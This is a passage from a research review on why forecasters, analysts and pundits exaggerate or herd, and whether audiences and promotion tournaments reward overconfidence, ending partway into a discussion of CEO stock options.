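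Monroe and colleagues prove that two competing forecasters will both report nearly what they believe if neither is a strong favorite and each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts. These conditions imply that each thinks she has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. They fail in a long contest between two people of different ability, because the better one pulls ahead. A large group of good forecasters may not be honest either, because each has to beat the best score among all the others, which is likely to be a lucky one. Monroe and colleagues suggest that this is why skilled forecasters such as Landgraf still submit extreme forecasts. Organizers can change the incentive by choosing the winner partly by lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without some randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice in every case.

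### Economic forecasters

Economic forecasters also compete for publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market in which some customers follow forecasters' accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. The forecasters all share the same accurate beliefs, but they publish different forecasts, and the spread of those forecasts resembles the true probability distribution of the outcome, much as two of the three rain forecasters bet on rain and one bet against it. A client who saw the spread might think the economists disagreed, when they had only chosen different forecasts to compete for publicity.

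The model implies that forecasters whose employers value publicity most should stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 20 years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, sorting the forecasters into six industries. Those at banks and industrial corporations, which have the most reason to want accuracy, tended to stay closest to the consensus. In a 1997 version of the paper, they reported that the consensus was more accurate than virtually every forecaster, yet many departed from it substantially and regularly.

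Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, estimated the size of the exaggeration from 1,318 year-ahead growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that an honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of 0.13, but the actual weight was 0.27, about twice that. With information of this quality, the formula for a pure contest gives a weight of 0.32, so the forecasters behaved more like contestants than like honest reporters. They predicted average growth of 2.7% and it turned out to be 3.2%, so they were not being optimistic.

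The estimate is less certain than it looks. Its standard error of 0.012 assumes independent data, but the 1,318 forecasts concern only 33 yearly growth rates. The method also assumes the public expectation is the same every year. When everyone can see a recession coming, all the forecasts fall together, so the method counts some of that shared news as private information. Marinovic and colleagues also accept that sincere overconfidence could explain the result. Forecasters who thought their private information was about 2.4 times as precise as it was would have given it the same weight even with no prize to win.

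Owen Lamont, a financial economist who once worked for a forecasting firm, looked instead at how forecasts change over a career. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, he used two decades of *Business Week* forecasts and found that as forecasters become older and more established, their forecasts become more radical and significantly less accurate. He told *The University of Chicago Magazine* that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation". Established forecasters may have a better idea of their own ability, or may be able to survive a bad miss that would end a beginner's career.

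Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's, though he argued that a difference between the surveys might explain both findings. One difference is that *Business Week* names its forecasters and the Philadelphia survey does not. If forecasters exaggerate for publicity, they should do so less when they are anonymous.

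But anonymity may have little effect on what forecasters report. Industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues say that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous survey than in the named one, the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters reported honestly when anonymous. Comparing the two kinds of survey therefore doesn't reliably measure how much forecasters misreport.

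### Securities analysts

Stock analysts forecast company earnings often enough to allow a sharper test of exaggeration. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $2.00 a share and an analyst says $2.20. If $2.20 is her honest median estimate, actual earnings should fall below forecasts like hers half the time. They should fall below more often if she exaggerates good news, and less often if she shades her forecasts toward the consensus. Bernhardt and colleagues ran this test in 2006 and found that analysts exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen judge that the best studies of earnings forecasts clearly support this conclusion.

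Analysts who publish late have an extra advantage because they have seen the other forecasts and can place their own just beyond them, as the rain forecaster did by saying 61% when the others had said 60%. Bernhardt and Kutsoati found that late forecasters tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

Analysts may exaggerate in some of their work, but they seem to herd when they recommend buying or selling shares. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jegadeesh and Kim, in which share prices moved more when a recommendation was further from the consensus. This suggests that analysts usually stay closer to the consensus than their own information warrants, so investors take an unusual recommendation as a sign of strong information.

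Hong and Kubik found in 2003 that analysts with a history of optimistic forecasts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. Employers may want optimism because it helps win investment-banking business and trading commissions, and because companies give friendly analysts better access. The contest in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model would not produce this optimism, since it rewards pessimistic outliers as much as optimistic ones.

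### Toward the crowd or away from it

Most forecasters want both to win and to look well informed. Marinovic and colleagues combined the two aims in one model and calculated where the balance tips. If θ is the importance of reputation relative to the contest, forecasters exaggerate when

θ < τν / 2(τ + ν)

and herd when θ is above that level. They are honest only at the exact tipping point. For the *Business Week* forecasters, the estimated θ was about a third of what honesty would have required, and too imprecise to rule out zero.

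Prizes give forecasters a reason to stand out when the best forecaster gets nearly all the attention and the second best gets almost none. Rewards that accumulate over many forecasts can have the opposite effect, even on the same website. Sempere and Lawsen describe Metaculus's points system, under which a forecaster generally loses points only by being both confident and wrong. One of them, a top-50 forecaster there, thought someone could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the community's median on every question. A cash prize for the top three would give that person a reason to depart from the median.

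Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and linked this to their greater risk of losing their jobs after a bold forecast. This agrees with Lamont's finding about economists. However, experienced analysts also publish earlier, when there is less of a consensus to follow, which may explain some of their apparent boldness.

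Boldness can also come from knowledge. Clement and Tse, cited by Marinovic and colleagues, found that analysts with better records were more likely to be bold, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd. Lamont found the reverse among economists. Clarke and Subramanian found that the boldest analysts had either the best or the worst records. The worst resemble the weak contestants in Monroe and colleagues' model, who need to gamble to win. The best don't hedge as the model's expert does, perhaps because analysts with secure jobs are free to publish what they think.

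The number of rivals affects exaggeration and optimism differently. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' contest, forecasts spread further apart as more people enter, because each forecaster has more competitors to differ from. Hong and Kacperczyk studied mergers between brokerage houses, which reduced the number of analysts covering a company, and found that the remaining analysts became more optimistic. More competition may therefore make analysts' forecasts less optimistic while giving each analyst a stronger reason to exaggerate what only she knows.

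## Do the media and audiences reward confident pundits?

Employers and investors can compare the numbers that economists and stock analysts publish with the outcome. Pundits depend on the producers who book them and the audiences who follow them, few of whom keep count of a pundit's mistakes. In *The Problem with Punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two views of this market. Optimists think pundits compete for discerning buyers, so those with bad records lose their platforms. Skeptics think the media cater to popular prejudice, so the most famous pundits could be among the least accurate.

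### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Tetlock tested these views by collecting experts' forecasts on politics and economics for about 20 years. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience gave him 82,361 probability estimates. An essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) mentions about 28,000 predictions. The two figures are consistent if most predictions consisted of three probabilities.

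Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who gave them one, seven and two points was stating probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, or how well their probabilities separated what happened from what didn't.

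The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Experience and specialist knowledge made little difference to accuracy, but thinking style mattered. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they explained most things with one big idea, such as Marxism or free markets, and foxes if they combined many smaller ideas and readily admitted exceptions. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. Collins adds that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the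 amount they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

### Are famous experts more overconfident?

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports that more balanced thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less prominent (r = 0.28). These correlations are modest. If the traits follow bell curves, about 62% of the more balanced half of the experts would be in the less overconfident half, and about 59% would be in the less prominent half. With no relationship, both figures would be 50%.

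If thinking style were the only thing connecting overconfidence and fame, their correlation would be about 0.10, the product of these two figures. Tetlock also linked overconfidence and fame directly. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review of the book, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues outside the limelight.

Fame is hard to measure. Tetlock wrote in his article on punditry that hedgehogs "pile up more hits on Google", which suggests he relied at least partly on search results. A search count doesn't distinguish frequent television guests from much-cited professors, and it includes pages that mock the expert.

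Tetlock cautions that causation probably runs both ways. Overconfidence may lead to fame, because the media may seek out overconfident experts as more quotable, and those experts may also be more eager for media attention. Fame could also make experts more confident, if they come to believe what they repeatedly argue in public, as the debaters did. Researchers would need to measure experts' confidence before and after they became famous to tell these explanations apart.

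The experts in Tetlock's study were anonymous, so they had no audience to impress. This makes their overconfidence more likely to have been sincere than a television pundit's. But Collins points out that they also had little at stake and may have answered many questions without much thought. Some may have repeated their public positions, as economic forecasters reportedly do in anonymous surveys.

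### Confidence or drama?

Tetlock asked Knowledge at Wharton's listeners to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One is very confident that fundamentalists will stage a coup within a couple of years. The other describes forces on both sides and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. Tetlock thinks the producer will obviously choose the first.

But the first expert also has a more exciting story. Menand suggests that producers want forecasts viewers couldn't have come up with themselves, which is a reason to prefer surprising predictions, however sure the expert sounds. A fairer test of confidence's appeal would have the producer choose between an expert who is certain that nothing will change and one who thinks a coup is possible. If the producer invites the second, drama matters more than confidence.

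The experts Tetlock considers the worst overclaimers were both dramatic and overconfident. "Boomsters" gave a 65% probability to optimistic scenarios, such as rapid growth in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 15% of these came true. "Doomsters" gave 70% to pessimistic ones, such as the breakup of Canada, and 12% came true. A producer who chose these experts for their dramatic stories would have booked overconfident guests even without caring about confidence.

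### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*. He argues that by avoiding questions experts would have considered "dumb", Tetlock left out the subjects on which they have a solid consensus. In his view, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not about the core findings of their fields. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan added that Tetlock made random guessing look better than it is by offering only reasonable answers to choose from. In the one major comparison with laypeople, Berkeley psychology students did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

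Caplan's objection weakens the claim that experts predict little better than chance. It matters less for the comparison between famous and obscure experts, as long as both groups answered similar questions. Even then, hard questions make confident experts look worse. Suppose one expert always says 90% and another always says 65%. If both are right 60% of the time on hard questions, the first is overconfident by 30 points and the second by five. If both are right 90% of the time on easy questions, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is underconfident by 25 points. But television programs have little reason to invite pundits to discuss settled questions, so Tetlock's questions were probably close to the kind that pundits answer.

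Confident experts also do less harm to people who listen to many of them than to people who follow only one. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because many of the hedgehogs' extreme errors canceled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes.

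### Sports pundits on Twitter

Tetlock's results don't show whether producers impose confident pundits on audiences or audiences want them. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tried to answer this with data from Twitter, where people choose whom to follow. Smith and Wooten expected confidence to be popular because people find uncertainty unpleasant and will give up some accuracy to avoid it.

Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. They used search patterns to pick out 1.6 million predictions from more than a billion tweets. They judged the confidence of each prediction by the strength of its verb, using an existing ranking. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident, while "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professional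 pundits if Twitter had verified their accounts and as amateurs if it hadn't. They then estimated how confidence and accuracy were related to the number of followers, allowing for factors such as the age of the account and how often it tweeted.

Among professionals, being consistently confident was associated with nearly 17% more followers, and predicting every game correctly with only 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%.

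These figures probably understate how much audiences value accuracy. Many followers must have signed up before the playoffs, so the outcomes of these predictions could not have influenced their choice. The records were also short. The sportscaster Mike Greenberg, for example, made 13 predictions and got 15% right. Someone who picks 13 winners by tossing a coin will typically score about 14 percentage points above or below 50%, so such a short record is weak evidence of skill. A pundit's habit of using strong verbs is probably more stable, and followers may have seen it for years. Part of the gap between 17% and 3.5% could therefore arise because the study measured style more reliably than skill.

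The 17% figure also describes a larger difference in confidence than usually exists between pundits. In a small sample of verified accounts that Smith and Wooten list, the share of confident predictions ranges from 11% for the former football coach Lou Holtz to 53% for Greenberg. If the 17% compares always being confident with never being confident, the gap between Holtz and Greenberg would correspond to about 7% more followers.

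### Does "destroy" mean "certain"?

Verb strength is a poor measure of confidence. "Destroy" describes a big win, and someone can predict a big win without being sure of it. A fan who writes that the Bears will definitely beat the Dogs is sure of the result, even if the game may be close. The simplified search pattern that Smith and Wooten print would even match "the Bears might destroy the Dogs", though their full set of patterns may have been stricter. Strong verbs are also more fun to read, so they could attract followers who don't care how certain the pundit is.

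Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, used a more direct measure. They labeled tweets by how certain the author seemed that something would happen. This measure distinguishes "will win" from "may win" but treats "will destroy" and "will beat" as about equally certain. They used the labels to forecast winners, not to explain who becomes popular.

In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of re-election, then challenged a critic who thought the race was a toss-up to an even $1,000 bet, with the loser's money going to charity. Offering the bet did not imply more certainty than the forecast, because someone who believes in a 75% chance expects to come out $500 ahead on average. Smith and Wooten use Silver as an example of a confident pundit and call the bet bravado, which shows how easy it is to misread confidence.

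### Who wants the confidence?

Smith and Wooten conclude that audiences, not the media, create the demand for confident pundits. Amateur pundits who used strong language tended to have larger followings, as professionals did, even though amateurs have no network or newspaper telling them how to sound.

The amateurs' results suggest that pundits can gain from strong language without a broadcaster's help, but broadcasters may still influence who succeeds. Many people follow a professional because they have seen him on television. If producers prefer confident guests, those guests will gain followers even if viewers don't care about confidence, which could explain the 17% among professionals. The 20% among amateurs could have a different cause, since they may have become bolder as their followings grew or copied the style of popular professionals. Price and Stone's experiments are better evidence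 that audiences like overconfidence, because students preferred the overconfident advisor without a producer choosing for them, although they were choosing a financial advisor and not entertainment.

### Popular stock pickers

Investors lose money when they follow bad advice, so they have more reason than sports fans to seek out accurate forecasters. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studied 72 million messages on StockTwits, a social network for investors, and measured the skill of 29,475 people who posted there. The paper calls them all financial influencers, or "finfluencers", though half of those with a known follower count had ten followers or fewer.

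An algorithm from the financial data company Bloomberg classified each message as positive, neutral or negative about a stock. The researchers checked how the stock performed over the next 20 trading days, adjusting for overall market movements. A user did well if stocks rose after his positive messages and fell after his negative ones. Because luck strongly affects such results, they used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation between users came from skill.

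An estimated 28% of users were skilled, 17% had no skill, and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that their advice was worse than useless. Following skilled users would have earned up to 2.6% a month more than expected for the risk, while following antiskilled users would have lost 2.3% a month. These shares are more reliable than a judgment about any one user's skill, and fewer than 3% of users were unmistakably skilled.

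Skilled users had fewer followers than unskilled and antiskilled users, a pattern Kakhbod and colleagues also reported in the May 2025 version of the paper. Skilled users also posted less. A user who posted ten times as often as another was about three percentage points less likely to be skilled. Leaving aside neutral messages, a user who posted only positive messages was also about three percentage points less likely to be skilled than one who posted equal numbers of positive and negative messages.

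The study measured optimism and engagement, not confidence. Someone who writes that a share may rise a little and someone who is certain it will double can both count as positive. Bloomberg's data include a "confidence level" for each message, but this measures the reliability of the algorithm's classification. Skilled users posted neutral messages more often, which could reflect caution, but they might also have just been reporting company news.

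Several factors other than confidence could explain the popularity of bad advice on StockTwits. The Swiss Finance Institute says in *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026) that frequent, entertaining engagement seemed to matter most. Kakhbod and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to follow others who invest as they do. Antiskilled users tended to praise stocks that had just gone up, which would appeal to investors who had recently bought them.

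Media that check quality may improve the advice people get, even though the producers Tetlock describes seem to make it worse. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that about 94% of professional analysts have skill, compared with 56% of contributors to Seeking Alpha, an investment site that vets its authors, and 28% of StockTwits users. But they also cite a study in which StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha's, so the comparison is not settled.

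### Uncertain posts can attract more replies

Two recent studies of X found that uncertainty can attract attention too. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) analyzed 16,695 posts about Lebanon. Posts with signs of uncertainty, such as "I think", a rumor or a question, received about 25% more likes, reposts and replies than other posts, after adjusting for length, links and whether the account was verified. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (Soufan, 2026) examined 2,258 English posts about the Federal Reserve, inflation and American politics. Uncertain posts received about 13% more replies, but the increase in total engagement could have been due to chance (p = 0.094).

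Questions invite replies, so this part of the result may have little to do with how people react to hedged claims. The method also mislabeled many posts. When a native speaker checked 200 of the Arabic posts, only 47% of those classified as uncertain expressed uncertainty. Neither analysis accounted for how many followers the author already had. People may also reply to correct someone they don't trust. The studies suggest that a pundit can start a conversation by sounding unsure, but not that doing so will build a following.

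### What a field experiment would need

Following a pundit is free, so a large following is weaker evidence of trust than a client's fee. People may follow someone for news or entertainment, or to laugh at his mistakes. A few accounts also have most of the followers. On StockTwits, the average user had 1,037 followers, but the median user had ten.

Tetlock, Smith and Wooten, and Kakhbod and colleagues all found that accuracy brought little or no extra popularity. The three studies covered different subjects and measured accuracy in different ways, so together they are fairly good evidence that competition for attention doesn't weed out bad forecasters. Even people with a lot at stake sometimes ignore accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock report that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, warned that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He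 learned that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

The evidence that confidence itself attracts an audience is weaker. Only Tetlock measured overconfidence by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, and his evidence on fame is a correlation that doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of an exciting story. Smith and Wooten also found a correlation, and strong verbs may have been popular for reasons other than confidence.

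A field experiment could vary confidence while keeping the forecaster and the predicted event the same. A news site could randomly show readers one of two versions of a column, one giving an event a 70% chance and the other 90%, and count how many readers of each version subscribe to the columnist. A third version could keep the 70% but use more dramatic language, to test whether readers respond to certainty or style. The researchers would also need to track who stays subscribed once the outcome is known. To study producers, they could send programs pitches that differ only in how sure the expert sounds, and record which ones lead to invitations.

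Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 2% of readers normally subscribe and confidence raises that rate by 17%, Smith and Wooten's figure for professionals, to 2.34%. The researchers would need about 29,000 readers for each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should probably recruit readers who don't yet follow the columnist or his rivals, because existing habits can be hard to change. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges did not change whom followers of misinformation followed.

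## Why would promotion tournaments favour overconfident people?

In economists' models, a promotion tournament, a contest inside an organization for a higher post, could favor overconfident people because overconfidence changes how much risk people take or how hard they work. A company choosing its next chief executive has watched the candidates work for years and can compare their results, while clients and audiences often have little to judge an expert by except how sure he sounds. But the models don't require anyone to be swayed by a confident manner, and colleagues may even know who is overconfident.

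### Taking more risk than they realize

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, modeled managers of unknown ability who compete to become chief executive. Each manager chooses how risky a project to run, and the one with the best result is promoted, since a good result suggests ability. The managers dislike risk, so most of them choose safer projects than they otherwise would. An overconfident manager underestimates the risk of his projects, so he takes more risk and is more likely to produce an outstanding result.

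Suppose ten equally able managers each run a project, and the results follow bell curves with the same average. Each picks the riskiest project he can tolerate, one he believes has a standard deviation of $1 million. Nine are right, but the tenth underestimates the risk by half, so his project's standard deviation is actually $2 million. He gets the best result about 24% of the time, compared with about 8.5% for each of his colleagues.

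The best of his nine colleagues will typically finish about $1.5 million above average. He has a 23% chance of doing at least that well, compared with 7% for any one colleague. He is also the most likely to finish last, which happens about 24% of the time, but in the tournament finishing last is no worse for him than finishing second.

The size of his advantage depends on the number of competitors:

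| Managers competing | Chance if all took the same risk | Overconfident manager's chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% |

With only one rival, the advantage disappears, because the overconfident manager's result is as likely to fall below the rival's as above it, however widely it varies. Extra risk helps only when an average result would not be enough to win.

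With enough competitors, he can have an advantage even if his projects lose money. If they earned $500,000 less than his colleagues' on average, he would still finish first among the ten about 17% of the time. Repeated promotions can also concentrate overconfident people near the top. If the next level has groups of ten with two such managers in each, one of the two will win about 43% of the time. That assumes they keep underestimating risk after promotion, which is plausible if overconfidence is as stable as Lawson and colleagues found.

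Managers who judge risk correctly could take the same gamble on purpose, as some forecasters do in contests, but their dislike of risk discourages them. Overconfident managers take it more readily because they don't realize how large it is.

The advantage also depends on the board judging managers by their results without allowing for risk. Suppose ability varies between managers with a standard deviation of $500,000, and luck accounts for the rest of the variation in results. A result $2 million above average then suggests that a cautious manager's ability is worth $500,000 more than average, but that the overconfident manager's is worth only $125,000 more. A board that knew about the risk and corrected for it in this way would rate the overconfident manager highest only about 2% of the time.

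### Working harder to reach the final

Many promotions come down to two candidates, where extra risk gives no advantage. Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Overconfidence and Strategic Behavior in Elimination Contests*, show that overconfidence can still help by changing effort. In their model, four equally able people compete in two semifinals, and the winners meet in a final. The winner gets a large prize, the runner-up a smaller one and the other two nothing. If one player puts in effort a and a rival puts in b, and a is at least as large as b, the first player's chance of winning is

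1 − ½(b/a)^α,

where α measures how much effort matters. An overconfident player thinks his rival's chance, the part after the minus sign, is smaller than it is. He divides it by a number λ greater than 1. With a λ of 1.1, he thinks he has a 55% chance against an equal who works just as hard.

This bias has two opposite effects in the semifinal. He overrates his chance of winning the final, so he works harder to reach it. But he also thinks he is already likely to win the semifinal, so extra effort seems less worthwhile. Chen and Santos-Pinto call these the encouragement effect and the complacency effect. The final has no later round to work towards, so only the complacency effect remains, and he works less than his rival.

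The table gives his real chances in an example where α is 0.9 and the winner's prize is worth five times the runner-up's. Chen and Santos-Pinto use these values to illustrate the case where λ is 1.1. The other rows and the last column come from applying their formulas to other cases.

| His estimate of his chance against an equal who works just as hard | Wins semifinal | Wins final if he reaches it | Wins contest | Wins contest if runner-up gets nothing |
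|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no bias) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 54% | 48% | 26% | 35% |
| 67% | 57% | 44% | 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 54% | 40% | 22% | 34% |
| 83% | 48% | 35% | 17% | 30% |

With the five-to-one prizes, a small bias makes the overconfident player a narrow favorite. He wins 26.0% of the time, compared with 25.4% for each player in the other semifinal and 23.1% for his semifinal rival. With a larger bias, he is less likely to win than the players in the other semifinal, who gain from the prospect of meeting a complacent opponent.

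The slightly overconfident player has a much larger advantage when the runner-up gets nothing, because reaching the final is then worth very little to an unbiased player. Two unbiased finalists would each spend effort worth 45% of the prize for a 50% chance of winning it, which leaves an expected gain of 5% of the prize. The overconfident player expects to win 53% of the time with effort worth 42% of the prize, so he values a place in the final at about 11% of the prize. That is more than twice its value to his semifinal rival, so he works much harder to get there.

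Effort must also have a large enough effect on who wins. Chen and Santos-Pinto show that the overconfident player can be the favorite only if α is above about 0.4, which means that a player who works twice as hard as her rival must have at least a 62% chance of winning. Even then, the gap between the prizes has to be large.

Much of his advantage comes from discouraging his rival. In the example with five-to-one prizes and a small bias, he works only about 1% harder in the semifinal than he would without the bias, while his rival works 7% less. She does so because she knows he is overconfident and expects him to fight hard for a place in the final. If she and the other players didn't know, his chance of winning the contest would be 24.4%, slightly lower than with no bias. In an online appendix, Chen and Santos-Pinto find that a hidden bias can still make him the favorite, but under stricter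 conditions. With an α of 0.9, the winner's prize must be at least 7.7 times the runner-up's, compared with 3.7 times when rivals can see the bias.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) found in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* that when two otherwise equal players compete in only one round, the more overconfident one works less. With more than two players, overconfidence can raise effort even in one round.

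### When an early win feeds the bias

In Chen and Santos-Pinto's model, the overconfident player is as biased in the final as in the semifinal, but a real manager learns about himself from winning a promotion. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026) modeled this learning in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*. A newcomer who may have high or low ability competes against three established rivals whose ability everyone knows, like an outside hire competing for a partnership in a law firm. The newcomer is overconfident, meaning he overestimates the probability that his ability is high.

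Suppose a high-ability newcomer would win his semifinal two times in three and a low-ability one would win one time in three. If the true probability that he has high ability is 10% but he believes it is 30%, his bias is 20 percentage points. After a win, the correct probability is 18%, but he raises his estimate to 46%, so the bias grows to 28 points. If the true probability is 70% and he believes it is 90%, a win raises these figures to 82% and 95%, and the bias shrinks to 12 points. An early promotion therefore increases overconfidence most in people who are unlikely to have high ability, even though they correctly update their initial beliefs after the win.

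In the final, the newcomer may work more or less hard than his rival, depending on how his two possible abilities compare with hers. If high ability would make him stronger than her by as much as low ability would make him weaker, as in the example, they work equally hard. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that in this balanced case, overconfidence raises his true chance of winning the whole contest. It makes him work harder relative to his semifinal rival, and that gain outweighs a small loss in the final. They could not solve the model for all abilities, but their simulations gave the same result in cases well away from the balanced one.

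### Why the promoted worker may be less able

In these elimination contests, the winner automatically gets the post. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes*, instead let the company choose whom to promote. They study how greater overconfidence among men might contribute to gaps in promotion and pay, but their model applies to any two workers who differ only in overconfidence.

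Each worker's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, and neither worker knows his or her own. Output depends on ability multiplied by effort, so a more able worker produces more in an extra hour. The overconfident worker overestimates his ability and therefore what an extra hour will produce, so he works more hours. He also learns more on the job, because skill grows with effort. The company sees what each worker produces, works out their abilities correctly and promotes whichever worker will be more productive in the higher post.

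In one of the paper's numerical examples, the overconfident worker thinks the average ability of people like him is 0.67, when it is really 0.50. He works about 5% harder than his colleague and wins the promotion 53.2% of the time, although he expected to win it 70% of the time. His ability averages 0.656 when he is promoted, compared with 0.677 for his colleague when she is, because the skill he gains from extra practice lets him win even when he is slightly less able than she is. That skill more than makes up for his lower ability, so he is still slightly more productive in the new post, at 1.305 against 1.294.

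The company therefore has a good reason to promote him and isn't fooled by his confidence. His advantage is small, though, and depends on how effort turns into skill. When Bastani and colleagues made skill a quarter as responsive to effort, his chance of promotion fell to 51.1%. If effort adds the same amount of skill whatever a person's ability, the two workers try equally hard and his advantage disappears. With some other distributions of ability, the overconfident worker might even be complacent and work less.

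The models also rely on different errors. Goel and Thakor's managers are overprecise, meaning they underestimate how uncertain their projects' outcomes are. Bastani and colleagues' worker overestimates his ability, as does Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's newcomer. Chen and Santos-Pinto also class their player's error as overestimation, although overrating one's chance of beating an equal is close to overplacement too.

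A manager who knows his own ability but underestimates the risk of his projects would benefit in the ten-manager tournament. In Bastani and colleagues' main model, a worker who was merely too sure that his ability was average would work no harder than anyone else. Evidence that chief executives overrate their own skill would therefore fit the explanations based on effort, but it would not show that they reached the top by underestimating risk.

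### Why a company might want an overconfident leader

In Bastani and colleagues' model, the company gains from the promoted worker's extra practice. Goel and Thakor describe a benefit of overconfidence that comes once the winner is in charge. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want the chief executive to accept any project that is profitable on average. But a chief executive has much of his career and wealth tied up in one company, and may turn down good projects because they are risky. Moderate overconfidence can offset this caution.

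Suppose a certain kind of project loses $4 million on average, and the chief executive gets a report estimating the profit from one of them. The best estimate gives 50% weight to the report and 50% to the average loss, so shareholders would want him to go ahead whenever the report forecasts a profit of more than $4 million. Because he dislikes the remaining uncertainty, he insists on an expected profit of at least $3 million. The table gives the lowest forecast he would accept, assuming that this minimum shrinks in line with the uncertainty he sees.

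| Weight he gives the report | Lowest forecast he accepts |
|---:|---:|
| 50% (correct) | $10.0 million |
| 60% | $6.7 million |
| 71% | $4.0 million |
| 90% | $1.1 million |

A cautious chief executive who gives the report the correct weight rejects every project with a forecast between $4 million and $10 million, though shareholders would want them all. One who trusts the report somewhat too much makes better decisions for shareholders, and at a weight of 71% his overconfidence fully offsets his caution. At 90% he accepts projects that lose money on average. Lower risk aversion alone would not lead him to do this, because even someone indifferent to risk would reject a project that he correctly expected to lose money. Goel and Thakor likewise find that overconfidence raises the company's value only up to a point and that its effect differs from that of lower risk aversion.

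They also find that overconfident chief executives invest too little in producing information. Someone who already trusts the first report too much sees little reason to pay for another. Even the moderate overconfidence that makes a cautious leader bolder has this drawback.

Other theories suggest further benefits. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite Van den Steen's argument that overconfident leaders attract like-minded employees by committing to a course of action. Chen and Santos-Pinto cite Hackbarth's argument that overconfident chief executives borrow more, which leaves them less money to divert to their own purposes. Both theories give a board a reason to accept overconfident winners, but neither explains how overconfident people win the tournament.

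In Goel and Thakor's model, the board dismisses chief executives who are much too overconfident or much too timid, but the tournament doesn't reliably screen out the overconfident ones before they are promoted. Among the ten managers, one who saw only a quarter of the real risk would win about 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the one who saw half. The company does best with a moderately overconfident leader, but a contest for the best result gives the most overconfident manager the best chance of promotion.

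## Are overconfident people in fact promoted to leadership and trading posts?

If people at the top turn out to be overconfident, boards may have picked them for reasons like those in the tournament models, overconfident people may have been more eager to apply, or the job may have made them overconfident. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how confident the candidates were before the promotion and who else could have got the post. They have data on both for American chief executives, and although the measure of confidence is crude, the data suggest that companies promote overconfident managers more often. The evidence that overconfident people put themselves forward comes mainly from one experiment, and there is little evidence on traders.

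### Reading overconfidence from stock options

Chief executives rarely state probabilities that outsiders can score, so the economists Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied how executives handle their own stock options. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $20 and the share now trades at $40, he can exercise the option and sell the share for a $20 gain, or he can wait. If the share then falls by a quarter, to $30, he loses half his gain. Much of his wealth and his career already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in once the gain was large. Malmendier and Tate treat chief executives who repeatedly fail to do so as overconfident about the returns they can produce.

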